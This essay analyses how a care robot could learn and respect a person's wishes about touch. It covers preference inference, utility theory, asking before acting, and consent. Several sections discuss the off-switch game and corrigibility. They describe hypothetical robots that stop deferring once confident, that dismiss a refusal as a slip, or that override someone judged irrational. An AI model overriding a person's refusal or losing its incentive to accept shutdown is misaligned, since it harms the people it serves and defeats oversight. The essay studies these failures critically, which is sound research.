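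The simulations did worse on the economic games, in which people decided how much to share or whether to trust someone. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulation with both interview and survey data had an error of 0.29, while people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. People were fairly consistent, so there was something personal to predict, but two hours of conversation hadn't revealed it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake. Similarly, a woman might say she is "not a hugger" but hug everyone who comes to the door.

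#### When the questions are new

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, giving each twin one person's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared people's answers with their twins'. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

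| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 the same model scored with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the twins identified who would answer higher or lower than others on each question. It was about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people.

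One measure can improve while the other stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one person rates their lack of control at 2 out of 7 and another rates theirs at 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. If it learns more about them and predicts 3 and 5, it puts them in the right order but is still wrong by one point each time. A robot needs more than the right order, because it could know that Mara would enjoy a hug less than her neighbour Tom would without knowing whether she would enjoy it at all.

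The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. A robot relying on such a twin might therefore predict that someone who hates hugs would find them rather pleasant, as most people do. The correlations were even lower for questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation and for those with a socially desirable answer, and "Did you enjoy the robot's hug?" could be both kinds of question.

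Park and colleagues got better results because they used a newer model and their survey questions were about attitudes and circumstances that people often discuss when they talk about their lives, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version exceeded a correlation of 0.232, so a better model alone may not close the gap. A first hug from a robot is more like those new situations than a survey question about religion.

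*iNews* (2025) tested how well language models predict individual people's emotional reactions to news stories. With no information about the reader, the models came within one point of the correct rating more than 70 percent of the time, but according to the paper, predicting the population average for everyone would probably do about as well. The models gave the exact rating less than 40 percent of the time. Information about the reader improved the predictions substantially, though how much depended on the model. None of these tests involved touch.

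### Two baselines for any predictor

Whatever method the designers choose, they should compare its errors with two others. One is the error they would make by predicting the population average for everyone. The other is the difference between a person's own ratings of the same action on two occasions. The useful figure is how much of the distance between them the predictor covers:

share of the gap closed = (error of the average − error of the predictor) / (error of the average − difference on repeat)

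Suppose people rate a hug from 0 to 10. The average rating differs from their individual ratings by 2.0 points, the predictor's estimates differ by 1.7, and people's own earlier ratings differ by 1.2. The predictor therefore achieves 0.3 points of a possible 0.8-point improvement over the average, or 38 percent. On Peng and colleagues' measure of accuracy, the predictor would score 83 percent and the average 80 percent, and a company could advertise the predictor's score without mentioning the average's.

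By the same calculation, Park and colleagues' best simulation without extra training closed about two-thirds of the gap on the survey and none of it on the economic games. An earlier version of their paper reported a "relative accuracy" of 85 percent, which is accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. That ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are. On the current data, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 percent.

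A person's consistency is a benchmark for predicting her reactions, but a robot's predictions can exceed it. If a person welcomes a hug on 80 percent of days, her answers on two random days will match only 68 percent of the time. A robot that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time, so it can predict her answer better than her own earlier answer does, even with no information about her mood.

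Designers should also correlate predicted and actual ratings across people, one action at a time. If they instead correlate the ratings across many actions for each person, the correlation can be high even for a model with no information about that person, because people agree about many of the actions.

To test predictions about an untried action, the designers have to withhold all of the person's responses to that action from the predictor. If it has learned from some of Mara's hugs, predicting her response to the next one shows only that it can extrapolate from hugs. The designers should give it her responses to handshakes and nods, have it predict how she would rate a hug, and then compare that prediction with her actual rating. They could also ask Mara for her own forecast before the hug, to check whether the robot's prediction contains anything she couldn't have told it.

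Some people will refuse the hug, as they should be able to, and so will never rate it. They would probably have disliked it most, so leaving them out of the test makes the predictor look safer than it is. The designers can at least record the refusals and report how often the robot had predicted that those people would enjoy the hug.

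## Choice, felt experience and considered approval as guides to action

Suppose the robot could predict perfectly whether Mara would choose a hug, how the hug would feel to her, and whether she would approve of it on reflection. It would still need to know which prediction to act on when they conflicted. More data can't settle that, because the answer depends on what the robot is supposed to do for her.

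### What she chooses

Mara's body and home are her own, so if she picks the handshake, she doesn't have to give the robot a reason. A robot that follows her choices doesn't need a theory of what is good for her, and she can correct its mistakes by choosing differently next time. Choices are also easier to observe than feelings.

But people choose things for reasons other than wanting them. Mara may accept a hug because she has always hugged visitors, because refusing seems rude, or because she thinks the robot is reaching for her shopping. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes research in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference couldn't explain. It also cites Amartya Sen's argument that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A woman who has had brisk carers for years may have stopped hoping for gentle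 ones, and her choices would make her look content.

A record of what someone chose doesn't show why they chose it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who puts their career ahead of their relationships. That person's choices look the same whether they come from ambition or from giving in to social pressure.

### Why watching her for longer doesn't help

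Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't separate Mara's wishes from her mistakes using her behaviour alone, however long it watches her. They model a person as a reward function R, which contains what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her habits and biases. The robot can observe only her behaviour, the policy π, and every pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains it equally well.

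Suppose the robot opens its arms and Mara steps into them. Here are four explanations:

| Value of the hug to her | Value of refusing | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She picks the better option |
| 0 | 0 | She accepts whatever anyone offers |
| −1 | 0 | She accepts whatever anyone offers |
| −1 | 0 | She picks the worse option |

All four predict that she will accept the hug, but she enjoys it in only one of them.

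If Mara turns down a glass of warm milk, the robot can rule out the explanation that she accepts everything. But the last explanation still fits, because she might love warm milk and refuse it for that reason. The same reasoning applies to any behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wanted the opposite of everything Mara wants, and always acted against their own wants, would behave exactly like Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the robot already knows what Mara would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing more by observing her.

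They also use an earlier theorem to show how large a loss this ignorance could cause. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and the robot hugs Mara with probability q and otherwise nods. If a hug is worth −1 to her and a nod 1, she loses 2q on average compared with the best action. If the values are reversed, she loses 2(1 − q). The robot can minimise the worst-case loss by tossing a fair coin, which makes her average loss 1 either way, half the largest possible loss. The theorem shows that no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

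When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both signs barely lengthens the program, so comparing program lengths doesn't distinguish Mara from her opposite. They also argue that the true explanation is longer than some absurd ones, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength. That last step is a conjecture, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

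People nevertheless understand each other fairly well. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they must share *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model makes one such assumption, that people usually choose what they prefer, and this rules out the last row of the table. But the model treats mistakes as random, and politeness isn't random. If Mara accepts nine hugs in ten only to be polite, the model will infer that a hug is worth 2.2 more to her than refusing one.

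Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because saying "that was lovely" is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume something about when she is sincere. A designer could reasonably tell the robot to trust what she says in private over what she does when its arms are already open, but would have to defend that rule as a judgement about people.

Knowing how a person decides could also help an AI infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could interpret her reasoning correctly could tell which she wants.

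### How it feels

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's decision. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels. People can report it moment by moment, as *instant utility*, or when they look back, as *remembered utility*. The total experienced utility of an episode is roughly its instant utility added up over time.

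A robot that serves experienced utility is guided by how Mara feels at the time. It could also serve someone with advanced dementia who can no longer compare three greetings but still visibly enjoys having her hand held. Even people who can compare the greetings may choose badly, because they mispredict their feelings. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) give two reasons for this in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*: people underestimate how far they will get used to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

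#### Choosing the longer pain

The best-known evidence that people choose against their own experience is a cold-water experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. The longer trial differed only in adding half a minute of milder pain. The researchers varied which trial came first, then asked each student which one he would rather repeat.

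Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Throughout both trials, they had turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, their discomfort averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and during the long trial's extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 did. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

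Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end* pattern, in which people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one. They describe an earlier experiment in which people read someone's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. People thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort and raised the total from 15 to 19. Their judgements match the average of the peak and final ratings, which is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one.

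A robot that fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the students' choices would conclude that the longer trial was worth about 0.8 more to them, while one that added up their dial readings would conclude that the shorter trial was better. The same could happen with hugs. Mara might dislike being squeezed but still prefer a hug that ended with a long, gentle release to a shorter one with less total discomfort.

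The students may not have been wrong, since someone might accept half a minute of mild pain for a better memory, which outlasts the pain. Kahneman and colleagues reply that nothing in the students' comments suggested such a bargain. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. Most students knew which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge. After comparing the two durations, one muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". So their choices were probably mistakes, though the pain was moderate and nobody actually had to repeat a trial.

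#### A pleasant touch that she doesn't want

Experience is still not a safe guide, because a touch can feel good and be unwelcome, as fast stroking was on average in the experiment on touch satiety. The mismatch would be much worse if the robot learned to imitate how Mara's late husband held her and did so while she was half asleep. She might feel happier than she had in months, then be horrified to learn that the robot had been holding her. A robot that measured only her feelings would record a success until she found out, so it would have a reason to hide the truth from her.

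### What she would approve of

A third approach is to serve what Mara would endorse if she were informed and calm. This still defers to her judgment but corrects some of her errors. If the robot tries to steady her and she pulls away because she thinks it is about to knock her over, her informed wish is a better guide than her reaction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard such informed preferences as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

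The robot never observes this calm Mara, so it has to guess what she would think. Someone also has to decide how much she knows, such as whether she should know that hugs may relieve stress, or that the robot's manufacturer earns more when she uses it often. Edelman and colleagues argue that the idea of "full information" depends on value judgements from outside the theory.

Reflection may not lead to one answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people judged their own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people also change in ways that make them neither better nor worse informed. If Mara comes to love the robot's hugs after a year, it isn't clear whether the robot should act on her current preferences or those she had when she let it in.

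The greater danger is that the robot will overrule Mara. Suppose it believes that her own decisions will bring her 7 points of what she truly wants, and that perfect decisions would bring 10. It can then gain 3 points by deciding for her. In a simple model, Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a robot "would take control away from an irrational human", and nearly everyone is somewhat irrational. They acknowledge that the model leaves out self-determination. A designer could add self-determination as something Mara values, but a robot that underestimated how much she values it would still take over.

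Medicine has a more limited version of considered approval. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) explains, bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those that people form under coercion or because of illness. They ask whether a patient is capable of deciding, which is easier to judge than what an ideal version of her would decide. If she is capable, she can refuse treatment, even for a bad reason.

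### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind these approaches, that a general-purpose system should aim to satisfy a person's preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and from reasons, and those values don't always rank the options. Mara may be unable to compare a hug, which would comfort her, with a nod, which would preserve her dignity. A reward function would still have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Preferences also change with the situation and with other people's opinions. When preferences conflict, the system needs another standard for choosing which to serve, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the norms that suit its role.

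They argue that developers of language models already do something like this. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. HuggieBot's volunteers instead rated how much they loved or hated each response.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing how firmly to shake Mara's hand is probably narrow enough. Their ideal general assistant admits that it is uncertain about what Mara wants, and doesn't assume that a preference from one situation holds in another. It helps her with hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It respects her values, which may matter more than her latest request, and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people. It still has to learn what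 Mara likes, but it uses this information to help her well rather than treating it as a score to maximise.

#### Replies to the argument

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that norms may encode exclusion, domination or harm. A norm that patients should do as they are told would be an example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, but Li notes that this puts the burden on the affected groups, and that the result may depend on the institutions available to them. Bedridden patients, for example, would have difficulty attending a meeting.

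Norms can also be vague. "Treat her with dignity" doesn't settle whether the robot should offer a hug. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that judging whether an answer follows a specific rule, such as not helping with illegal activity, takes less discretion than judging which of two answers is "more harmless". "Ask before lifting" is similarly easier to check than "be considerate". But specific rules can fail in unexpected situations. Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They want systems to represent the reasons behind norms as well as the wording, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

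It may be unclear which role a robot has. Mara's robot could be a nurse, a porter or a sort of house guest, and people don't expect porters to hug them. Li observes that nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for her, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment.

Even the right role leaves out much of what is particular to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes roles as a source of defaults, but notes that someone may privately hold a stricter standard of confidentiality than her institution requires. A patient may object to something a hospital considers routine. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) therefore proposes that systems adapt to each person within fixed limits, such as rules about safety and accuracy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the system to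 learn each user's preferences. The remaining disagreement is about whether, within those limits, the system should try to satisfy the user or to be a good assistant to her.

### A patient who hates being lifted

Suppose Mara breaks her hip and has to spend several weeks in bed. She wants to sit by the window, but she hates being lifted because it makes her feel helpless. The robot is strong enough to carry her there.

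If the AI follows a person's choices, the wording of its questions matters, because she may say yes to "Would you like to sit by the window?" and no to "May I pick you up?" It should therefore ask about the whole plan, including the lift, and offer any alternatives, such as a hoist. If she agrees and then grimaces on the way, she hasn't changed her choice unless she also tells the AI to put her down.

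A robot guided by experienced utility would add up how she feels over time. Suppose being lifted is 6 points worse than lying in bed and takes 40 seconds each way, while sitting by the window is 1 point better and lasts two hours. She loses 8 point-minutes during the two lifts and gains 120 by the window, so the robot should move her. If it scored only her reactions during the lift, it would leave her in bed every day. Even if it counted everything she felt, it could still choose wrongly. If the chair hurt but she wanted to have lunch with her grandchildren, the robot might keep her in bed to spare her the pain.

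The robot could ask Mara the evening before what she would approve of. She might tell it to ignore her grimaces and stop only if she says so, which would help it interpret her reactions the next day. But if she refuses to be moved at all in the morning, the robot might reason that she would want to avoid pressure sores if she were calm and informed, and pick her up anyway.

A robot that followed the norms of nursing would explain what it was about to do, use the least unpleasant method and stop when Mara asked. Li notes that nurses and physicians share the principles of autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). Autonomy and beneficence both favour moving Mara as long as she wants to be moved, but they may conflict when she refuses. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) asks whether an AI caregiver should override a person's wishes when her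 best interest requires it. A designer who gives the robot a nurse's role still has to answer that question. Unless the role includes a rule that her refusal is final, only the robot that follows her choices has a firm reason to leave her in bed that morning.

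## Choosing an action under uncertainty, and asking first

On the robot's first day, Mara hasn't agreed to anything or refused anything, so the robot has only its belief about her to act on. The usual rule is to pick the action with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a hug, a handshake and a nod were worth 2, 1 and 0 to people of type A, and −2, 0 and 1 to people of type B. The robot began with a 60 percent probability that Mara was type A, so the expected value of a hug was

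0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4

The same calculation gives 0.6 for a handshake and 0.4 for a nod, so the robot should shake her hand. Both types rank handshakes second, so a handshake is a good choice when the robot can't tell which type she is. The calculation assumes that rewards fitted to people's choices also measure how much a greeting matters to them, but they measure this only indirectly.

### What a question is worth

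Suppose the robot asks Mara whether she likes hugs and she answers truthfully. It can then hug her if she is type A and nod if she is type B. Before hearing her answer, it expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, which is 1.0 more than from the handshake. The question is therefore worth asking if its drawbacks for her, including the interruption, effort and any embarrassment, total less than 1.0.

Asking becomes less valuable as the robot learns from her behaviour. These are the figures at the start, after she takes a handshake over a hug, and after she also takes a nod over a handshake (differences calculated before rounding):

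| Probability of type A | Best greeting without asking | Its expected value | Expected value with a truthful answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Handshake | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.31 | Nod | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.14 | Nod | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.29 |

If a question costs her 0.5, the robot should still ask after her first choice but not after her second.

Politeness also makes a question less valuable. If half of type B people said they liked hugs just to be polite, a "yes" would raise the probability of type A only from 60 to 75 percent, and the value of asking at the first meeting would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. The robot might get a more honest answer from "Hug, handshake or neither?" than from "Would you like a hug?", because Mara could choose a handshake without turning the robot down.

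### When one mistake is much worse than another

With these values, a hug is the best greeting when the probability of type A exceeds 0.67. But an unwanted hug could be far worse for Mara than a missed one. If the harm of an unwanted hug to type B people were 10 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 0.91. At a probability of 0.8, the robot would then shake her hand instead of hugging her, and the value of asking would rise from 0.6 to 1.0.

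The designers can't get the 10 from people's choices. If they had put −10 into the choice model from the start, the probability of type A would have dropped to 29 percent instead of 31 when Mara chose the handshake over the hug. Her choice therefore gives almost no evidence about which figure is right. The designers have to estimate the harm in some other way, such as by asking people about unwanted touch they have experienced, and then defend the estimate.

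They may also want a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The strictest, *maximin*, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A robot following it would never hug Mara while there was any chance that she was type B, so she might never get a hug even if she loved them. A milder rule picks the action with the best average across its worst 10 percent of outcomes. If an unwanted hug scores −10 and Mara is 95 percent likely to be type A, the hug has a higher expected value than the handshake, 1.4 against 0.95. But the worst 10 percent of outcomes average −4 for the hug and 0.5 for the handshake, so a robot following the milder rule shakes her hand. It would hug her without asking only if it were more than 99 percent sure that she was type A.

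### Why a touch is a bad experiment

A robot that always avoids uncertain actions learns little about them, so many learning systems do the opposite. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, studied a robot that picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. One version of it used a standard method called LinUCB, which chooses the action with the highest value of

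predicted success + α × uncertainty

where α is a positive number that sets how adventurous the robot is. If it is unsure whether a tilted fork works on banana, that uncertainty counts in favour of trying. In the researchers' simulations, the robot had up to ten attempts at each kind of food, and a failure cost it only a little time.

The same formula would make a robot more likely to hug Mara *because* it didn't know whether she could bear it. The experiment could harm her, and the robot couldn't start over with her as it could with a new slice of banana. If the hug frightened her, she might flinch at the next handshake too, which would make her later reactions less reliable as evidence, or she might switch the robot off for good.

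Subtracting the uncertainty instead of adding it would protect her, but then the robot might never find out that she loves hugs. A better solution is to let it explore without touching her. It can ask, or open its arms at a distance and see what she does. If she agrees to try a hug, it can begin with a brief, light one. Designers can also prevent the robot from trying an action on its own initiative if her worst plausible reaction falls below a set minimum. HuggieBot's rule against gestures with below-neutral average ratings is a crude version of this, because it ignores who is being hugged.

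### When a feeding robot should ask

It is safer for a robot to ask before touching something, but answering constant questions is exhausting. Banerjee and colleagues measured this burden in an online study with 14 people who had mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. For most of the study, participants added numbers or transcribed a video while a simulated robot interrupted them every minute or two. It might ask them to name a fruit in a picture, draw a box around some food, or explain why it had failed to pick something up. On a normalised scale, workload averaged 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.28.

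The researchers used these ratings to train a model that predicts how burdensome the next question will be, given the questions the robot has already asked. The robot then asks for help if

G > w × predicted workload

where w sets how much the burden counts. G is the most the robot could plausibly lose by trusting its favourite action, calculated as an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best one. Suppose it expects one way of using the fork to succeed 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent. If both estimates could be off by 20 points, G is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a light question is worth asking. If they could be off by only 5 points, G is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0, and the robot should go ahead by itself.

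Nineteen people tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It mostly asked for help with the banana, which it struggled with. Its success was 26 percent higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it increased people's workload 47 percent less than one that always asked. Only one participant, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, had a mobility limitation. This person reported little workload with any version, perhaps because they were used to asking for help every day.

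The simulations suggest that a robot that tries to spare disabled people the trouble of answering questions could end up giving them worse help. When the robot predicted workload with a model trained on people without limitations, it asked about 87 percent of foods, and its attempts succeeded 67 percent of the time on average. With the model trained on people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about 33 percent and succeeded 34 percent of the time, barely better than the 29 percent it achieved without asking. These averages come from only three runs, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

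More interaction doesn't always burden people more. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gave people a single button for correcting a service robot. The success rate rose from 55 to 86 percent, and people felt less anxious even though they interacted with the robot more. However, they were watching it closely at an event, and some didn't press the button even when it failed. A robot that relies on people to object needs to make sure they notice what it is doing. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), people discussing a feeding robot for social meals wanted it to communicate little and unobtrusively, but they wanted to know when it was about to act.

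An AI can also ask fewer questions by sensing the answers. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses a wearable device to estimate when someone wants the next bite. The researchers asked participants separately whether they felt in control and whether the method took mental effort, which is sensible because a robot could reduce mental effort by leaving people out of the decision.

Banerjee and colleagues treat an answer only as information, and assume that the person knows the best way to pick up the food. Once the robot is confident about how to pick up carrots, it has no reason to ask about them again. But when Mara says yes to a hug, she also gives the robot permission. A robot that was 99 percent sure she wanted a hug would learn almost nothing by asking, but most people would still expect it to ask.

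### Why an uncertain robot would accept a refusal

Some researchers have tried to show that uncertainty about what a person wants is enough to make a robot respect a refusal. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both aim for whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three principles for such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

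The best-known example comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, announce what it would like to do and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value. Switching off is worth 0.

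Suppose the action is a hug, with the original values of 2 and −2, and Mara always allows a hug she would like and stops one she wouldn't. At a 60 percent probability of type A, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Hugging her at once is worth 0.4, so Δ is 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off if the person decides as reliably as Mara does, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad for the person. Waiting helps because the person stops the robot only when the action would have done harm.

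This works only if Mara's refusal depends on what she wants. If the robot treated her "no" as a random event, like lightning cutting off its power, waiting would never be better than both alternatives.

#### When the robot becomes sure

The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident. At a 95 percent probability of type A, Δ is only 0.1, and as the uncertainty disappears, so does the incentive. That would do no harm if Mara never made mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes does, with

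π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, Mara makes the right decision about a hug 88 percent of the time. The robot then does better by waiting only while the probability of type A is below 88 percent. Above that, it trusts its own guess more than it trusts her answer, and the mathematics tells it to hug her without waiting. If an unwanted hug were worth −10, she would rarely allow one by mistake, and the robot would go on waiting until it was about 98 percent sure.

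Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, but that the same argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A robot has to estimate how reliable a person's decisions are, though, and if it wrongly concluded that Mara was confused, it would have less reason to listen to her. Similarly, in simulations from *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), an agent prefers to ask when it is uncertain and believes the human is close to rational.

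*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because the AI will ask so often that it is of little use. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the AI can each know things the other doesn't. The AI always has reason to defer if the human knows everything it knows. Otherwise, making the human better informed can sometimes give the AI reason to defer less.

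The most serious objection is that the robot may be confident but wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward function a system works with can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Mara could run into this problem if she loved handshakes and fitted neither type. Suppose she chooses a handshake over a hug ten times in a row. The robot will be about 99.999 percent sure that she is type B, who like nods best, and will calculate that asking is worth about 0.00002. If she then requests a handshake, the robot can dismiss the request as a slip, because its model predicts that type B people choose a handshake over a nod 27 percent of the time.

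AI alignment researchers use the term *fully updated deference* for the general worry that once a system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Defenders of assistance games reply that if the system's model allowed for the truth and it learned correctly, it would be serving people well by then. They see the real problem as models that leave out the truth. This seems mathematically right, but it doesn't help much in Mara's hallway, because nobody can list every kind of person who might open the door. And even if the robot were right that Mara would enjoy a hug, it would wrong her by hugging her after she had said no.

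### Permission as a term or a condition

A designer could give permission a place in the reward function by subtracting a penalty λ whenever the robot touches someone who hasn't agreed:

maximise E[r(a)] − λ × (1 if she hasn't agreed to a, otherwise 0)

Suppose Mara is in bed with her broken hip and refuses to be lifted. If the penalty λ is 10 and the robot estimates that moving her is worth 12, it will pick her up. A penalty of 100 would make this rarer, but a large enough estimated benefit would still outweigh her refusal. The estimate could easily be wrong, and the robot is most likely to ignore her when it overestimates the benefit.

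The alternative is to limit which actions the robot may consider:

maximise E[r(a)] over the actions a that are in C

C contains the actions she has agreed to and those that need no permission, such as the robot staying where it is. An error in r might now make the robot suggest the lift too often, but it couldn't make the robot lift her. Her refusal takes absolute priority over comfort and health. Decision theorists call utilities that allow such priorities *non-Archimedean*, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that AI safety requires them.

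*CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that treated a person's diet in this way. The robot had a record that the user was vegetarian and a memory that a covered pan contained carrot. When it lifted the lid and found meat, it corrected its memory and declined to serve anything. It could also recover when an operator disturbed it while it was carrying suitable food. Similarly, a robot that hugs people should work around a cushion that gets in the way of its arm, but it shouldn't treat Mara as an obstacle if she steps back. The University of Southampton project also combines learning about individual users with constraints on what the robot may decide.

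Requiring Mara's permission before the robot touches her also has problems. If she trips, the robot has no time to ask before it catches her, so she would have to give permission for emergencies in advance. The robot also has to judge whether she has agreed, and "mm" can mean yes or "I'm not listening". If it acted whenever it was at least 99 percent sure she had agreed, up to one touch in a hundred could be without permission, even if its probabilities were accurate. If it is in doubt about an ordinary touch, it should treat the answer as no.

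A person's ability to refuse is easier to protect because doing so doesn't require a good model of the person. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the reward function is wrong. For a hugging robot, that module could be a simple circuit or program that opens the arms when the person pulls back, regardless of what the rest of the software infers about her.

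### Open arms, and letting go

*The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes HuggieBot 2.0, a robot that used a camera to detect someone coming towards it. It started a hug when the person came within 2.45 metres, after checking that their average distance was shrinking so that it wouldn't hug someone who was walking away. It also asked, "Can I have a hug, please?", but according to a later paper by Block and colleagues, it spoke after the hug had begun.

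HuggieBot 3.0 does this in two stages. It lifts its arms and asks the question, then waits as long as the person needs. It starts to close its arms only when the person walks forward. Sixteen people rated the naturalness of this way of starting a hug at 6.94 out of 10 on average. Twelve pilot users had given a three-stage version only 4.62, so adding steps doesn't necessarily make an invitation feel better.

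The robot doesn't process the spoken answer, though many people said yes every time even knowing this. If Mara said "no, thank you" and walked forward to get to the kitchen, the robot would treat her movement as acceptance. It would also never hug someone who couldn't walk towards it, however clearly they agreed. A robot for Mara's home should therefore require a spoken yes or an equally clear gesture, and let a spoken no override any movement.

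Block and colleagues believe that the invitation explains why their users enjoyed being rubbed, patted and squeezed without warning during the hug. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with a robot nurse, people reacted badly when they thought the robot was touching them to comfort them. HuggieBot's users had chosen to enter the hug, so they may have felt partly responsible for the touching that followed. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because no group got the hugs without the invitation. The volunteers had also come to the laboratory to hug a robot, which might explain their enjoyment. Even if the invitation did help, accepting a hug doesn't mean agreeing to everything the robot might do during it.

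According to the review in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), consent to a robot can involve touch, distance and gaze, which standard models of informed consent leave out. People with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent. The review also describes an "illusion of informed consent" among factory workers, who may formally agree to work beside robots without understanding what that involves. *Mirror Skin* (2025) addresses part of this problem by showing people a robot's intended touch on the robot's own surface.

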